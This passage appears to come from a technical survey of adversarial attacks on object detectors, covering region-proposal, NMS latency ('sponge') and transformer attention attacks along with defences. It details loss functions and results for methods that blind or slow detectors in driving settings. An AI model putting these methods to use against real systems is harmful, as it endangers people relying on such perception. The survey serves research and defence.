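R-AP works very well against the detector whose RPN it attacks. It lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 59.2% to 5.1%, and all five detectors fell to between 9% and 27% of their clean scores.

The paper also claims that attacking the RPN "universally" degrades proposal-based models in a black-box fashion. "Universal" here means across models, and each image still needs its own perturbation. The table gives this claim little support. The perturbation that nearly destroyed the VGG-16 version only reduced the ResNet-50 version's score from 59.5% to 47.9%. Across all 20 pairs of different Faster R-CNN models, the victim kept 87% of its score on average, and never less than 74%. Every perturbation did more damage than random noise, so the effect is real but small. These models differ only in their backbones,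 so the attacks should have transferred well between them if sharing a proposal stage were enough.

Nguyen and colleagues list R-AP as a purely black-box attack, even though it needs gradients through an RPN and has nearly total success only against the RPN that supplied those gradients.

The summed perturbation worked better against R-FCN, the only detector in the table that contributed nothing to the sum. It cut R-FCN's score from 60.1% to 47.0%, while the best single perturbation cut it to 52.0%. R-FCN still kept 78% of its score under the sum. The sum's larger size probably explains only part of the improvement. If the five perturbations have equal length and are roughly orthogonal, half their sum is only about 12% longer than one of them, so most of the gain would come from combining different backbones. The five Faster R-CNN models all scored worse under the sum than under any other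 model's perturbation, but that isn't a black-box result, because each had contributed to the sum.

The results for instance segmentation are similar. The perturbation made on ResNet-101 lowered FCIS from 61.0% to 50.8% and Mask R-CNN from 60.3% to 51.0%. The summed perturbation lowered them to 45.9% and 43.6%, about three quarters of their original scores. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.7, the summed perturbation reduced the scores of FCIS, Mask R-CNN and R-FCN by a larger share (28% to 30%, against 22% to 28% at 0.5), as one would expect if some of the boxes still detected had moved.

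Li and colleagues compared R-AP only with random noise, so their tests can't show that proposals are a better target than final outputs. An outside comparison on PASCAL VOC, in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, suggests that they aren't, at least in the white-box case. R-AP lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.37% to 4.78%, a slightly smaller drop than DAG and TOG caused. It took 4.04 seconds per image, about half as long as DAG.

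### Proposals or features?

Some of the same researchers later tested why R-AP transfers badly. Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, kept the RPN as surrogate but replaced the loss. Their attack compares the network's features at three layers, $f_i$ for the clean image and $f'_i$ for the perturbed one, and minimises their average cosine similarity:

$$L_{\mathrm{feature}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{f_i \cdot f'_i}{\|f_i\|\,\|f'_i\|}.$$

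(At the clean image, the similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The published algorithm starts there, so presumably rounding errors get it moving.)

They also ran versions of R-AP's two losses under the same conditions, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale and at most 20 steps. The new shape loss pushes corrections away from their true values instead of towards 100,000. The table gives mAP in percent on 1,000 COCO images for perturbations made on the VGG-16 RPN.

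| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Objectness | 2 | 36 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Shape | 2 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 27 |
| Objectness and features | 0 | 8 | 14 | 27 | 15 |
| Features | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

All the losses defeat the VGG-16 detector, but only the feature losses transfer well. Adding the objectness loss to the feature loss makes transfer worse. The effect is larger when ResNet-101 is the surrogate, with the VGG-16 detector scoring 8% under the feature loss alone and 33% under both losses combined. Li and colleagues explain that losses based on the RPN's final outputs overfit to that particular RPN.

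They present TransRPN as an attack on the RPN, the "common bottleneck" of detectors, but their results suggest that it attacks the backbone. With VGG-16, the three layers are ordinary convolutional layers of the classifier that the RPN is built on. The loss uses no objectness scores or box corrections. The attack also works on models without an RPN, such as the SSD and YOLOv3 detectors in the table and the instance segmentation model YOLACT, which fell from 49% to 7%. Mask R-CNN, which has an RPN, fell from 54% to 2%.

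The choice of surrogate still matters. Perturbations made on the ResNet-50 RPN did much less damage than those made on VGG-16, even when the victim also used a ResNet-50 backbone. They left SSD with ResNet-50 at 31% and YOLOv3 at 17%.

### One perturbation for all proposals

For each image, R-AP needs up to 210 steps and the true boxes, which it uses to identify positive proposals. *G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) avoids both requirements at attack time by training a single perturbation that can be added to any image. The perturbation lowers the RPN's confidence in foreground and raises its confidence in background, so that the RPN classifies objects as background.

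The RPN suits a universal attack partly because the target output is the same everywhere. G-UAP's target is "background" for every anchor in every image, so it needs neither a wrong label for each proposal nor a count of the objects. By contrast, the perturbation that Metzen and colleagues trained to hide pedestrians had to make a segmentation model output road in one place and building in another. The RPN also applies the same filters at every position, so a pattern that suppresses objectness in one part of the image may do so elsewhere.

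Wu and colleagues tested the perturbation on three detectors and two datasets, and report that it lowers accuracy and transfers between models. An attacker can also refine it for a particular image, which Nguyen and colleagues say makes it more effective. This refinement loses some of the speed advantage of a universal perturbation.

### Attacking the surroundings as well

An object's surroundings can also affect whether the RPN proposes it. Zhang, Zhou and Li (2020) exploit this in an attack called CAP, described in *Contextual Adversarial Attacks For Object Detection*. They argue that attacks on classification and box position alone are weaker than they could be because they ignore context.

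CAP identifies regions likely to contain objects, along with the area around each one. It lowers the scores for object classes in this contextual area and raises the score for background. Nguyen and colleagues classify it as an attack on class scores, context and region proposals. Like R-AP, CAP limits the perturbation by PSNR, but it doesn't need the true boxes or labels.

Zhang and colleagues report that CAP reduced both mAP and recall to almost 0.00% on PASCAL VOC and COCO. Recall is the more useful figure because it approaches zero only if almost no real object has a correctly labelled box in roughly the right place.

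TOG's vanishing attack achieves a near-zero score without a context term, so such a score isn't strong evidence that context helps. CAP's more distinctive result may be that it also worked on weakly supervised detectors, which learn from labels for whole images instead of labelled boxes. Nguyen and colleagues list CAP as white-box only, so its success is little evidence that it would work on models whose internals the attacker can't see.

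### Detectors without a proposal stage

One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLOv3 have no separate proposal stage, and neither does the transformer detector DETR. For this reason, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* tested R-AP only on Faster R-CNN. R-AP also cannot target two-stage detectors that lack an RPN, such as the original R-CNN, which got its proposals from selective search, an algorithm that groups similar pixels.

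R-AP's losses could be adapted to some one-stage detectors, since TOG's vanishing attack already lowers YOLOv3's objectness scores. But YOLOv3's boxes are its final candidates, so there is no later classifier to deprive of proposals. An attacker can use one method against both one-stage and two-stage detectors by targeting the final candidates directly, as LGP does. Li and colleagues used LGP successfully on sixteen detectors across COCO and DOTA, a dataset of aerial photographs.

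## How can an attack exploit the step that removes duplicate boxes?

Most detectors, with or without a proposal stage, finish with non-maximum suppression (NMS). An attacker can't follow a gradient through NMS, but can change the boxes that go into it. NMS may then keep duplicate boxes or take much longer.

### Two boxes by hand

Suppose a detector puts two boxes around one dog, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. Both are 100 pixels square, and their centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally. NMS keeps the 0.9 box and computes its IoU with the other, which is 0.67, as in the earlier example of a misplaced box. If the NMS threshold is 0.5, NMS removes the 0.8 box because the IoU is above the threshold.

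If an attack shrinks both boxes to 20 × 20 around the same centres, they touch along one edge but share no area, so the IoU is 0 and the duplicate-removal step keeps both. Less shrinking is also enough, because the IoU for two squares of side $s$, at least 20 pixels wide, is $(s-20)/(s+20)$, which is below 0.5 when $s$ is under 60.

Shrinking a predicted box also reduces its overlap with the dog's true box. A 20 × 20 box inside a 100 × 100 true box has an IoU of 0.04, so it counts as a false alarm in an evaluation.

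### Filling the output with false boxes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, used this weakness against YOLOv3, which produces 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416×416 image. A candidate has to pass a confidence threshold before it reaches NMS, so the attack raises confidence and shrinks boxes together. For each attacked class, it minimises the average over that class's candidates of

$$\left(o_i\,p_i - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2,$$

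where $o_i$ is the objectness score, $p_i$ the highest class probability, $w_i$ and $h_i$ the size of the box, and $W$ and $H$ the size of the image. Because the second term squares the area, it acts mainly on large boxes. A 100-pixel square adds only 0.003 to the loss, while a confidence of 0.1 adds 0.81.

Wang and colleagues also tried two losses that compare boxes in pairs. One replaces the area term with the average IoU between boxes. The other keeps the area term and adds the inverse squared distance between centres, which pushes boxes apart. The table gives the success rates on ten COCO images. An attack succeeds if it cuts the loss by a chosen fraction.

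| Loss | Time per image | Cut of 30% | Cut of 50% | Cut of 70% | Cut of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and IoU | 2,376 s | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Confidence, area and distance | 1,549 s | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Confidence and area | 1,337 s | 100% | 100% | 70% | 40% |

The success rates are only roughly comparable, because a 50% cut in one loss isn't equivalent to a 50% cut in another. The running times are easier to compare, and Wang and colleagues chose the last loss, which still took 22 minutes per image on one graphics card.

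Even the weakest setting of the attack, a cut of 10%, made at least 90% of the final boxes false, and the strongest settings reached 99.9%. mAP, which was between 45% and 59% before the attack, fell to at most 17.8%, and to zero for cuts above 20%. Soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, didn't help, which is unsurprising because boxes that hardly overlap keep their scores.

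### Why more candidates take longer

Daedalus makes the detector's output useless. Other attacks aim to delay it, which Nguyen and colleagues class as attacks on availability.

A typical YOLO model divides a 640×640 image into grids with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. That gives 80², 40² and 20² cells, or 8,400 in total, and three anchors per cell make 25,200 candidates. If all of them passed the confidence threshold and none overlapped enough for deletion, NMS would have to compare every pair:

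$$\frac{25{,}200 \times 25{,}199}{2} \approx 318 \text{ million}.$$

An ordinary driving image sends about 80 candidates to NMS, which makes 3,160 pairs.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, describe the worst case as factorial in the number of candidates. This is a mistake. Each round removes one box and compares it with those left, so the rounds add up to the quadratic formula above. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, measured quadratic growth too. They approximate the time as

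$$T = s\left(|C|^2 + |B|\,|C|\right),$$

where $C$ is the set of candidates entering NMS, $B$ the set of boxes leaving it, and $s$ a constant for the hardware. Since $B$ can't be larger than $C$, letting every box survive at most doubles the time. For small numbers of candidates, fixed overheads hide the growth altogether.

### Phantom Sponges

Shapira and colleagues made a universal perturbation that slows YOLO down while trying to keep the real detections. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

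- The confidence term is the total shortfall of all candidates below the confidence threshold of 0.25, divided by the number of candidates. Once a candidate passes the threshold, this term stops pushing it.
- The area term is the average area of the boxes that pass, so it keeps them from deleting one another.
- The preservation term takes each object that the detector found in the clean image, finds the final box that now overlaps it most, and adds one minus their IoU.

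They trained the perturbation on 1,500 images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested it on 500 others, using YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model. The budget limits the perturbation's $L_2$ length. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 640×640, a budget of 30 allows a typical change of about 7 on the 0–255 scale, and a budget of 70 allows about 16.

| Setting | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
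|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Budget 30, preservation on | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Budget 70, preservation off | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

With the preservation term turned on, the perturbation creates phantom boxes near the sides of the image and leaves the centre, where objects usually appear, almost untouched. This depends on the images having similar layouts. On PASCAL VOC, which has more varied photographs, the same setting produced only 3,000 candidates and kept 72% of the objects.

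Shapira and colleagues argue that keeping the real objects helps the attack go unnoticed for longer. That might be true if nobody looks at the output, but the phantom objects still appear there. The researchers list removing them from the final output as future work.

### Overload

Overload, an attack by Chen and colleagues, drops the area and preservation terms and only raises the confidence of as many candidates as possible. It makes a new perturbation for each image. It divides the image into a grid and takes smaller steps in cells that are already full of boxes or that yield no more, which concentrates the changes in emptier regions.

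A test by Chen and colleagues on the Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots, supports leaving out the area term. They varied the NMS threshold on attacked images. At the median running time, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increased the number of remaining boxes from 550 to all 24,381, but increased the total time only from 200 to 245 milliseconds.

The next table gives the average time per image for YOLOv5, including NMS. The Phantom Sponges row uses the stronger setting, without preservation, on video.

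| Attack | Hardware | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Overload | Nvidia A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Overload | Nvidia A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| Overload | Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Phantom Sponges | Quadro T1000 | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms |

On the Jetson, Overload cut the rate from 43.5 images per second to 4.3. Attacking only a quarter of the images was enough to bring it down to 12.3. The tenfold slowdown is specific to this weak device, and the other cards slowed down by a factor of three to six. (Shapira and colleagues call their own video result a 251% increase, but the attacked time is 2.5 times the clean one, an increase of about 150%.)

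Overload also runs much faster than Daedalus. Chen and colleagues made 16 attacked images in about 3 minutes on one graphics card, while ten Daedalus images took about 145 minutes. They attribute the difference to tracking gradients through IoU calculations. But the loss that Wang and colleagues chose for Daedalus contains no IoU, so much of the time is probably spent on its repeated search for the best balance between damage and distortion.

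### A retest in realistic conditions

In the tests above, the attackers made each perturbation on the model they attacked. All three papers also describe perturbations made on several models at once, which could work when the attacker doesn't know which of those models is in use. Shapira and colleagues found that a perturbation made on YOLOv5s alone did not slow down YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but one made on all three models caused each to pass at least 11,800 candidates to NMS.

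*Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Monteuuis and colleagues, tested whether attacks of this kind work in realistic deployments and found very limited effects. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the tests covered Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms.

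None of the four attacks transferred to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version. The two universal perturbations also failed on new datasets, even when both the old and new datasets were of driving. This conflicts with the video result of Shapira and colleagues, who trained their perturbation on BDD100K and slowed detection on clips from LISA, another driving dataset. Universal perturbations may therefore transfer between some datasets but not others.

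Monteuuis and colleagues also conclude that NMS on a graphics processor can't exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds, because the models can't produce enough candidates. They timed NMS on artificial boxes and calculated how many would exceed the limit, rather than timing each attack on each platform. Four of the five attacked times in the table above are below 100 milliseconds, which fits this conclusion. The time on the Jetson NX doesn't fit, perhaps because its hardware or NMS code differed from theirs.

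The choice of time limit matters more. A camera that records 30 images per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and every attacked time in the table exceeds that. The survey also describes a newer attack that raised YOLOv5s's processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, although the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. With a gentler setting, the detector still found 64% of them, but processing took only 24 milliseconds.

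Attacks can delay newer models less. YOLOv8 produces about 8,000 candidate boxes where YOLOv5 produces about 25,000, which cuts the number of pairs of boxes to roughly a tenth. When NMS ran on an ordinary processor, the attacks could increase processing time to 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but to less than half a second for YOLOv8.

### What a cap on boxes can do

The obvious countermeasure is to limit the number of candidates that enter NMS. A cap of 1,000 would reduce the worst case from 318 million pairs to about 500,000. It would rarely affect a clean image, because the driving images averaged 80 candidates.

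A cap normally keeps the candidates with the highest confidence, so how many real objects the detector misses under attack depends on how the phantoms rank. Phantom Sponges stops raising a phantom's confidence at 0.25, so a cap should discard most of its phantoms before it discards a real car with a confidence of 0.9. Overload keeps raising confidence, and an attacker who knew about the cap could aim for 1,000 phantoms that outrank every real object. NMS would then be fast, but the detector would miss every object. Shapira and colleagues give a similar warning.

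Existing software limits the number of boxes, but these limits do little to prevent slowdowns. The NMS code from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, accepts up to 30,000 candidates, more than either model can produce. A second setting limits the final output to 300 boxes. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered it to 10, which reduced the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But as Gu and colleagues point out, the software applies this limit only after NMS finishes, so the smaller output doesn't show whether the delay changed. A limit of 10 would also discard real objects on a crowded street.

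The output limit could also save time if NMS stopped as soon as it had kept 300 boxes. The output would be identical, because NMS goes through the boxes in order of confidence, and 25,200 candidates would need at most about 7.5 million comparisons. The version that Ultralytics uses goes through the whole list before applying the limit.

A time limit is riskier than either cap because, as Chen and colleagues note, some software skips the remaining images in a batch when time runs out, which is the failure the attacker wants.

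Other defences act on the image or the model. On one small YOLOv8 model, JPEG compression returned the number of final boxes to normal for three of the four attacks, but Overload still left 55. PDM-Pure, which tries to remove perturbations from images, worked against all four. These tests counted boxes but didn't measure time, and they didn't include perturbations optimised to survive the defence. In a related setting, where a small device passes uncertain images to a server, such adaptive attacks defeated all twelve preprocessing methods tested, including JPEG.

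*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) defends against these attacks with adversarial training that takes the hardware into account. The survey reports that this training raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images per second. That is strong evidence that the defense works against the attacks tested, but it doesn't show whether the defense would withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it.

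### Detectors without NMS

Removing NMS prevents this kind of delay inside the detector. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer RT-DETR, none of which uses NMS. On an AGX Orin, a more powerful Jetson than the NX, the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal.

But the phantoms can still slow down the next program. In driving systems this is often a tracker, which matches the boxes in each video frame to objects from earlier frames. The tracker fills in a table of $T \times D$ possible matches between $T$ tracked objects and $D$ new boxes, and finding the best assignment can take time that grows with the cube of the larger of $T$ and $D$. Phantoms that persist also increase $T$ for later frames.

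TrackFlood therefore maximises a smooth count of the boxes above the confidence threshold, plus a term that spreads the boxes out so that the tracker treats them as separate objects. With a universal perturbation of 8/255, the total time for detection and tracking with ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, rose by 47% for YOLOv10, 18% for YOLO26 and 9% for RT-DETR, but the system still met its 33-millisecond deadline on every frame. Delays became severe only with a perturbation of 32/255, when YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. The worst combination with another tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

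At the smaller budget, capping the number of detections passed from the detector to the tracker did more harm than the delay it prevented. The cap reduced slowdowns from between 8% and 17% to between 1% and 3%, but the attack had caused no missed deadlines, and on clean video the cap let through only 42% to 67% of the detections.

Limiting the number of tracks and boxes inside the tracker looks more promising. TrackShield, described in the survey, caps both at each matching stage, at levels that clean video rarely exceeds. SlowTrack, an older attack on trackers, had raised ByteTrack's processing time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. The caps alone reduced it to 12.6, and adding rules that remove suspicious tracks reduced it to 6.3. On clean video, the full defence lowered tracking accuracy by about one point at a cautious setting, but from 57.2 to 14.7 at the most aggressive one. TrackShield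 also doesn't restore the tracking accuracy lost to the attack, which SlowTrack had reduced to 1.1.

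## How are anchor-free and transformer detectors attacked?

Many newer detectors have no anchor boxes, and transformer detectors such as DETR usually have no non-maximum suppression (NMS) either. PGD still works on them, but the attacker has to choose the targets differently. In an anchor-free detector, many points can produce a box for the same object. In a DETR-type detector, the prediction that corresponds to a given object can change between attack steps.

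### Peaks on a heatmap

CenterNet, an anchor-free detector from 2019, computes a heatmap for each class. The score at each point estimates how likely an object of that class is to be centred there. The network also predicts a box width and height at each point. CenterNet keeps the points that score at least as high as their eight neighbours and reports a box for each one whose score passes a threshold.

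Liao and colleagues found that changing the class of every peak CenterNet reports barely lowers mAP, because neighbouring points can replace those peaks.

Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.3 and three neighbouring points on the "person" heatmap score 0.25, 0.90 and 0.28. The attack lowers the middle point to 0.1 but happens to raise the point on its right to 0.35, which makes that point the new peak. If the points are 4 pixels apart and the person's box is 100 pixels wide, the new box is shifted by 4 pixels and has an IoU of 96/104, or 0.92, with the old one. That passes nine of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. The new box has much lower confidence, but mAP uses confidence only to rank boxes.

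Liao and colleagues also saw new peaks at the centres of a person's top and bottom halves. These peaks explain the steady mAP less well, because a box around exactly half a person has an IoU of only 0.5 with a box around the whole person. So either the new boxes covered more than half the person, or the nearby peaks account for most of the effect.

### The category-wise attack

The points that can take over from the original peaks usually score just below the detector's threshold. *Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls them runner-up points and attacks them along with the peaks. To find them, it uses a second, lower threshold of 0.1 and adds every point that scores above it for its most likely class to the target set for that class.

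The dense version of the attack changes nearly all pixels by a small amount. If $L_k$ is the total cross-entropy over the remaining targets of class $k$, each step is

$$g = \sum_k \frac{\nabla_x L_k}{\|\nabla_x L_k\|_\infty}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\varepsilon}{M}\,\mathrm{sgn}(g),$$

where $M$ is the maximum number of steps. No pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$ in total, so the attack needs no clipping to stay within the budget.

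Dividing each class's gradient by its largest absolute entry gives the classes similar influence on the sum, however many objects each has. Suppose the gradient for a crowd of people is (10, −5) and the gradient for one dog is (−1, 2). A plain sum gives (9, −3), where both entries have the same signs as in the crowd's gradient. After scaling, the gradients are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), which add up to (0.5, 0.5), so the second entry now has the same sign as in the dog's gradient.

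After each step, the attack drops the targets it has successfully attacked. The 2020 paper gives two rules for this. In its text, the attack drops a point when the point's score falls below 0.1, but in its pseudocode, it drops a point as soon as another class scores higher. The rule in the text is safer because each class has its own heatmap, so a point that scores 0.5 for "person" and 0.6 for "dog" could still produce a "person" detection.

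The sparse version changes as few pixels as possible. It takes one class at a time, starting with the one that has the highest total score, and repeats three steps:

- It finds a dense perturbation that gets the targets wrong, using a variant of DeepFool, a classifier attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary.
- It treats the boundary near that perturbed image as a flat plane and computes the direction $w$ at right angles to it.
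- It goes back to the image from before the dense perturbation and moves it across the plane by changing the pixel values with the largest entries in $w$.

For example, if $w$ is (3, 1, 1) and the image's dot product with $w$ must increase by 6 to reach the plane, adding 2 to only the first value is enough.

The table gives mAP in percent and the average time per image. DLA-34 and ResDCN-18 are CenterNet backbones. The figures for dense adversary generation (DAG) were measured on Faster R-CNN, the detector it targets.

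| Attack | Detector and dataset | Clean | Attacked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | CenterNet (ResDCN-18), PASCAL VOC | 67 | 7 | 0.3 s |
| Dense | CenterNet (DLA-34), PASCAL VOC | 77 | 5 | 0.7 s |
| Dense | CenterNet (DLA-34), COCO | 37 | 0.2 | 2.4 s |
| Sparse | CenterNet (DLA-34), PASCAL VOC | 77 | 11 | 91.5 s |
| Sparse | CenterNet (DLA-34), COCO | 37 | 3 | 216 s |
| DAG | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16), PASCAL VOC | 70 | 5 | 9.8 s |

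Liao and colleagues say that the dense attack is 14 times faster than DAG, but this compares attacks on different detectors. The dense attack's perturbations are also nearly twice as large, with a root mean square of about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale, against about 0.7 for DAG.

The sparse attack reportedly changes between 0.2% and 0.7% of the pixels on average. However, all 18 example perturbations in the 2020 paper change at least 2%, and one changes almost 12%. The reported averages look too low unless the example photographs are unusually hard to attack.

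Small objects were easier to hide than large ones. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because a large object has more heatmap points, all of which the attack has to suppress.

### From CenterNet to Faster R-CNN

Liao and colleagues saved their attacked images as JPEG files before testing transfer. This makes the test harder because compression discards fine detail. The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC. Faster R-CNN scored 71% on clean images in this test.

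| Attack and surrogate | Surrogate, before JPEG | Surrogate, after JPEG | Faster R-CNN, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ResDCN-18 | 7 | 10 | 61 |
| Dense, DLA-34 | 5 | 7 | 53 |
| Sparse, ResDCN-18 | 6 | 31 | 55 |
| Sparse, DLA-34 | 11 | 41 | 44 |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 5 | 60 | 60 |

Compression hardly affects the dense attack but removes most of DAG's effect, even on the model DAG attacked. This fits the earlier calculation that rounding to whole numbers would erase most of a DAG perturbation. Compression also makes the sparse attack much weaker, but the sparse attack does more damage to Faster R-CNN than the dense attack does.

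Liao and colleagues report a "transfer ratio" of 0.82 on Faster R-CNN for the best sparse attack. The ratio is the relative drop on Faster R-CNN (38%) divided by the drop on the surrogate after compression (47%), so a value close to 1 can mean that the attack is about equally weak on both models.

In each iteration, the published DAG algorithm sums the gradients of all the targets that are still correctly classified, so the category-wise attack paper is wrong to attribute DAG's slowness and poor transfer to attacking only one proposal at a time. A more likely reason is that DAG may leave its targets only barely misclassified. The category-wise attack, at least as the paper's text describes it, continues until the score is well below the detector's threshold.

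### Detectors that predict from every point

FCOS, another anchor-free detector, predicts each object from many points rather than depending on a single peak. It is trained to predict, at most points inside an object, the object's class and the distances to the four sides of its box. On a grid with one point every 8 pixels, a square 100 pixels wide contains about 150 points, and many of them produce nearly the same box. FCOS also gives each point a "centre-ness" score, which lowers the confidence of boxes predicted from near an object's edge, and then applies NMS.

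The runner-up problem is therefore much bigger here. If an attack suppresses the ten best points, others slightly farther out can produce almost the same box. The attacker can target every point with a reasonable score, or select a few for each object and update the selection as the image changes.

LGP, the vanishing attack that tracks ten candidates per object, takes the second approach. Li and colleagues used it on Rotated FCOS, a version of FCOS for tilted boxes in aerial photographs. It lowered mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 78.7% to 4.9% and the number of boxes from about 73,000 to 5,700. On COCO, LGP lowered the mAP of two other one-stage detectors from about 51% to 5.9% for TOOD and 11.2% for VFNet.

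Attacking more points can work better, though. On the anchor-free detector RepPoints, LGP started with about 100 targets per image and reduced mAP to 5.0%. An attack with a class-weighted loss started with about 4,000 targets and reduced mAP to 2.4%, with similar image quality. It was also faster, taking 8 seconds per image compared with 21 for LGP, because LGP searches thousands of candidates at every step to find its few targets.

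These tests used human labels to choose the targets, which a real attacker may not have. Li and colleagues report that choosing targets from the detector's own output on the clean image works better, lowering TOOD's mAP to 2.1%, compared with 5.9% when using labels. This makes sense because the attacker wants to remove the boxes that the detector produces.

### When the matching changes

To compute its training loss, DETR has to decide which of its 100 predictions belongs to which object. If object $i$ has class $c_i$ and box $b_i$, DETR looks for the one-to-one assignment $\sigma$ that minimises

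$$\sum_i \left[ -\hat p_{\sigma(i)}(c_i) + L_{\mathrm{box}}\big(b_i, \hat b_{\sigma(i)}\big) \right],$$

where $\hat p_j$ and $\hat b_j$ are the class probabilities and box of prediction $j$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment. The loss then compares each matched prediction with its object and trains all the others to output "no object".

An attack that simply raises this training loss also uses its matching, which can change during the attack. Suppose an image contains one dog. Prediction A gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and has a box error of 0.1, so its matching cost is −0.8. Prediction B has a probability of 0.5 and a box error of 0.2, so its cost is −0.3. DETR matches the dog with A because A has the lower cost. If the attack lowers A's probability to 0.3, A's cost rises to −0.2 and the match switches to B.

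The next step correctly attacks B, but A now counts as unmatched, so its target becomes "no object". Raising the loss also pushes A away from "no object", which may restore the dog detection and undo the attack's earlier progress.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls these shifting matches a "moving-target problem". It studies a defence that uses attacked images to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours planted in a model during training. On DINO, the defence worked better when it attacked every prediction whose IoU with the chosen object was above 0.5, whatever its class scores. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because the test measured how well the defence repaired the detector.

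A vanishing attack avoids the matching problem because, if the false list of objects is empty, the target for all 100 predictions is "no object" and there is nothing to match. LGP also avoids it by tracking boxes itself.

DETR's decoder, the part that turns image features into predictions, has several layers, and during training each layer makes its own predictions. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, designed an attack that uses these per-layer predictions. It first takes a small step that raises the classification loss at every layer, then runs a longer optimisation that tries to change the classes and worsen the boxes at every layer while keeping the perturbation small. The optimisation measures the perturbation from the image produced by the first step instead of the clean image, so the first step's change is not counted.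 Nazeri and colleagues also adapted FGSM, PGD and the CW attack to four versions of DETR, and concluded that DETR is about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors.

### Attacking attention

DETR's encoder, which sits between the backbone and the decoder, uses attention to combine information from different parts of the image. It treats the feature map as a list of positions called tokens. For each token, the encoder computes a raw score for every token, itself included, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The token's new features come from an average over all tokens using these weights. A token on a dog's leg can therefore include information from the dog's head.

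Earlier attacks on attention mostly used a visible patch that attracts the attention of all the other tokens. One, Attention-Fool, reduced DETR's mAP on COCO to 21.0%. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) describes a newer patch attack of this kind. But Deformable DETR and DINO use deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few points that the network selects, so one patch can't easily attract every token's attention.

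*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced AFOG, which perturbs the whole image faintly. The "attention" in the title is a map that AFOG learns so that it can concentrate the perturbation on vulnerable regions. The attack still optimises a detection loss. Yahn and colleagues tested it on twelve transformer detectors and report that it outperforms earlier attacks by up to 83%.

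Jayasundara and colleagues attack the detector's attention weights without using a detection loss, so changes in the matching can't interfere. They run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens inside every box with a confidence above 0.5. For each token, they create a corrupted version of the raw attention scores as a fixed target, then use PGD to find a perturbation that brings the real scores close to it.

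The table shows what each of the four kinds of corruption tested does to a token whose raw scores for three tokens are 4, 1 and 0, and the resulting mAP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds. The budget was 8/255, with ten steps.

| Corruption | Raw scores | Attention weights | DETR | DINO (Swin-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Make all scores equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
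| Reverse the ranking | 0, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Shuffle at random | 1, 4, 0 (for example) | 0.05, 0.94, 0.02 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Move the peak to the lowest score | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

The attack works better when it targets the raw scores rather than the weights after softmax, because softmax weakens the gradient. Targeting the weights left DETR with an mAP of 7 to 8%. The choice of encoder layer matters less. Attacking the last of the six layers worked best, but attacking any other single layer still left DETR with an mAP of 7.4% or less.

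The next table compares the attack with AFOG on eight detectors, using equal scores as the target throughout. The last six are versions of DINO with different backbones.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
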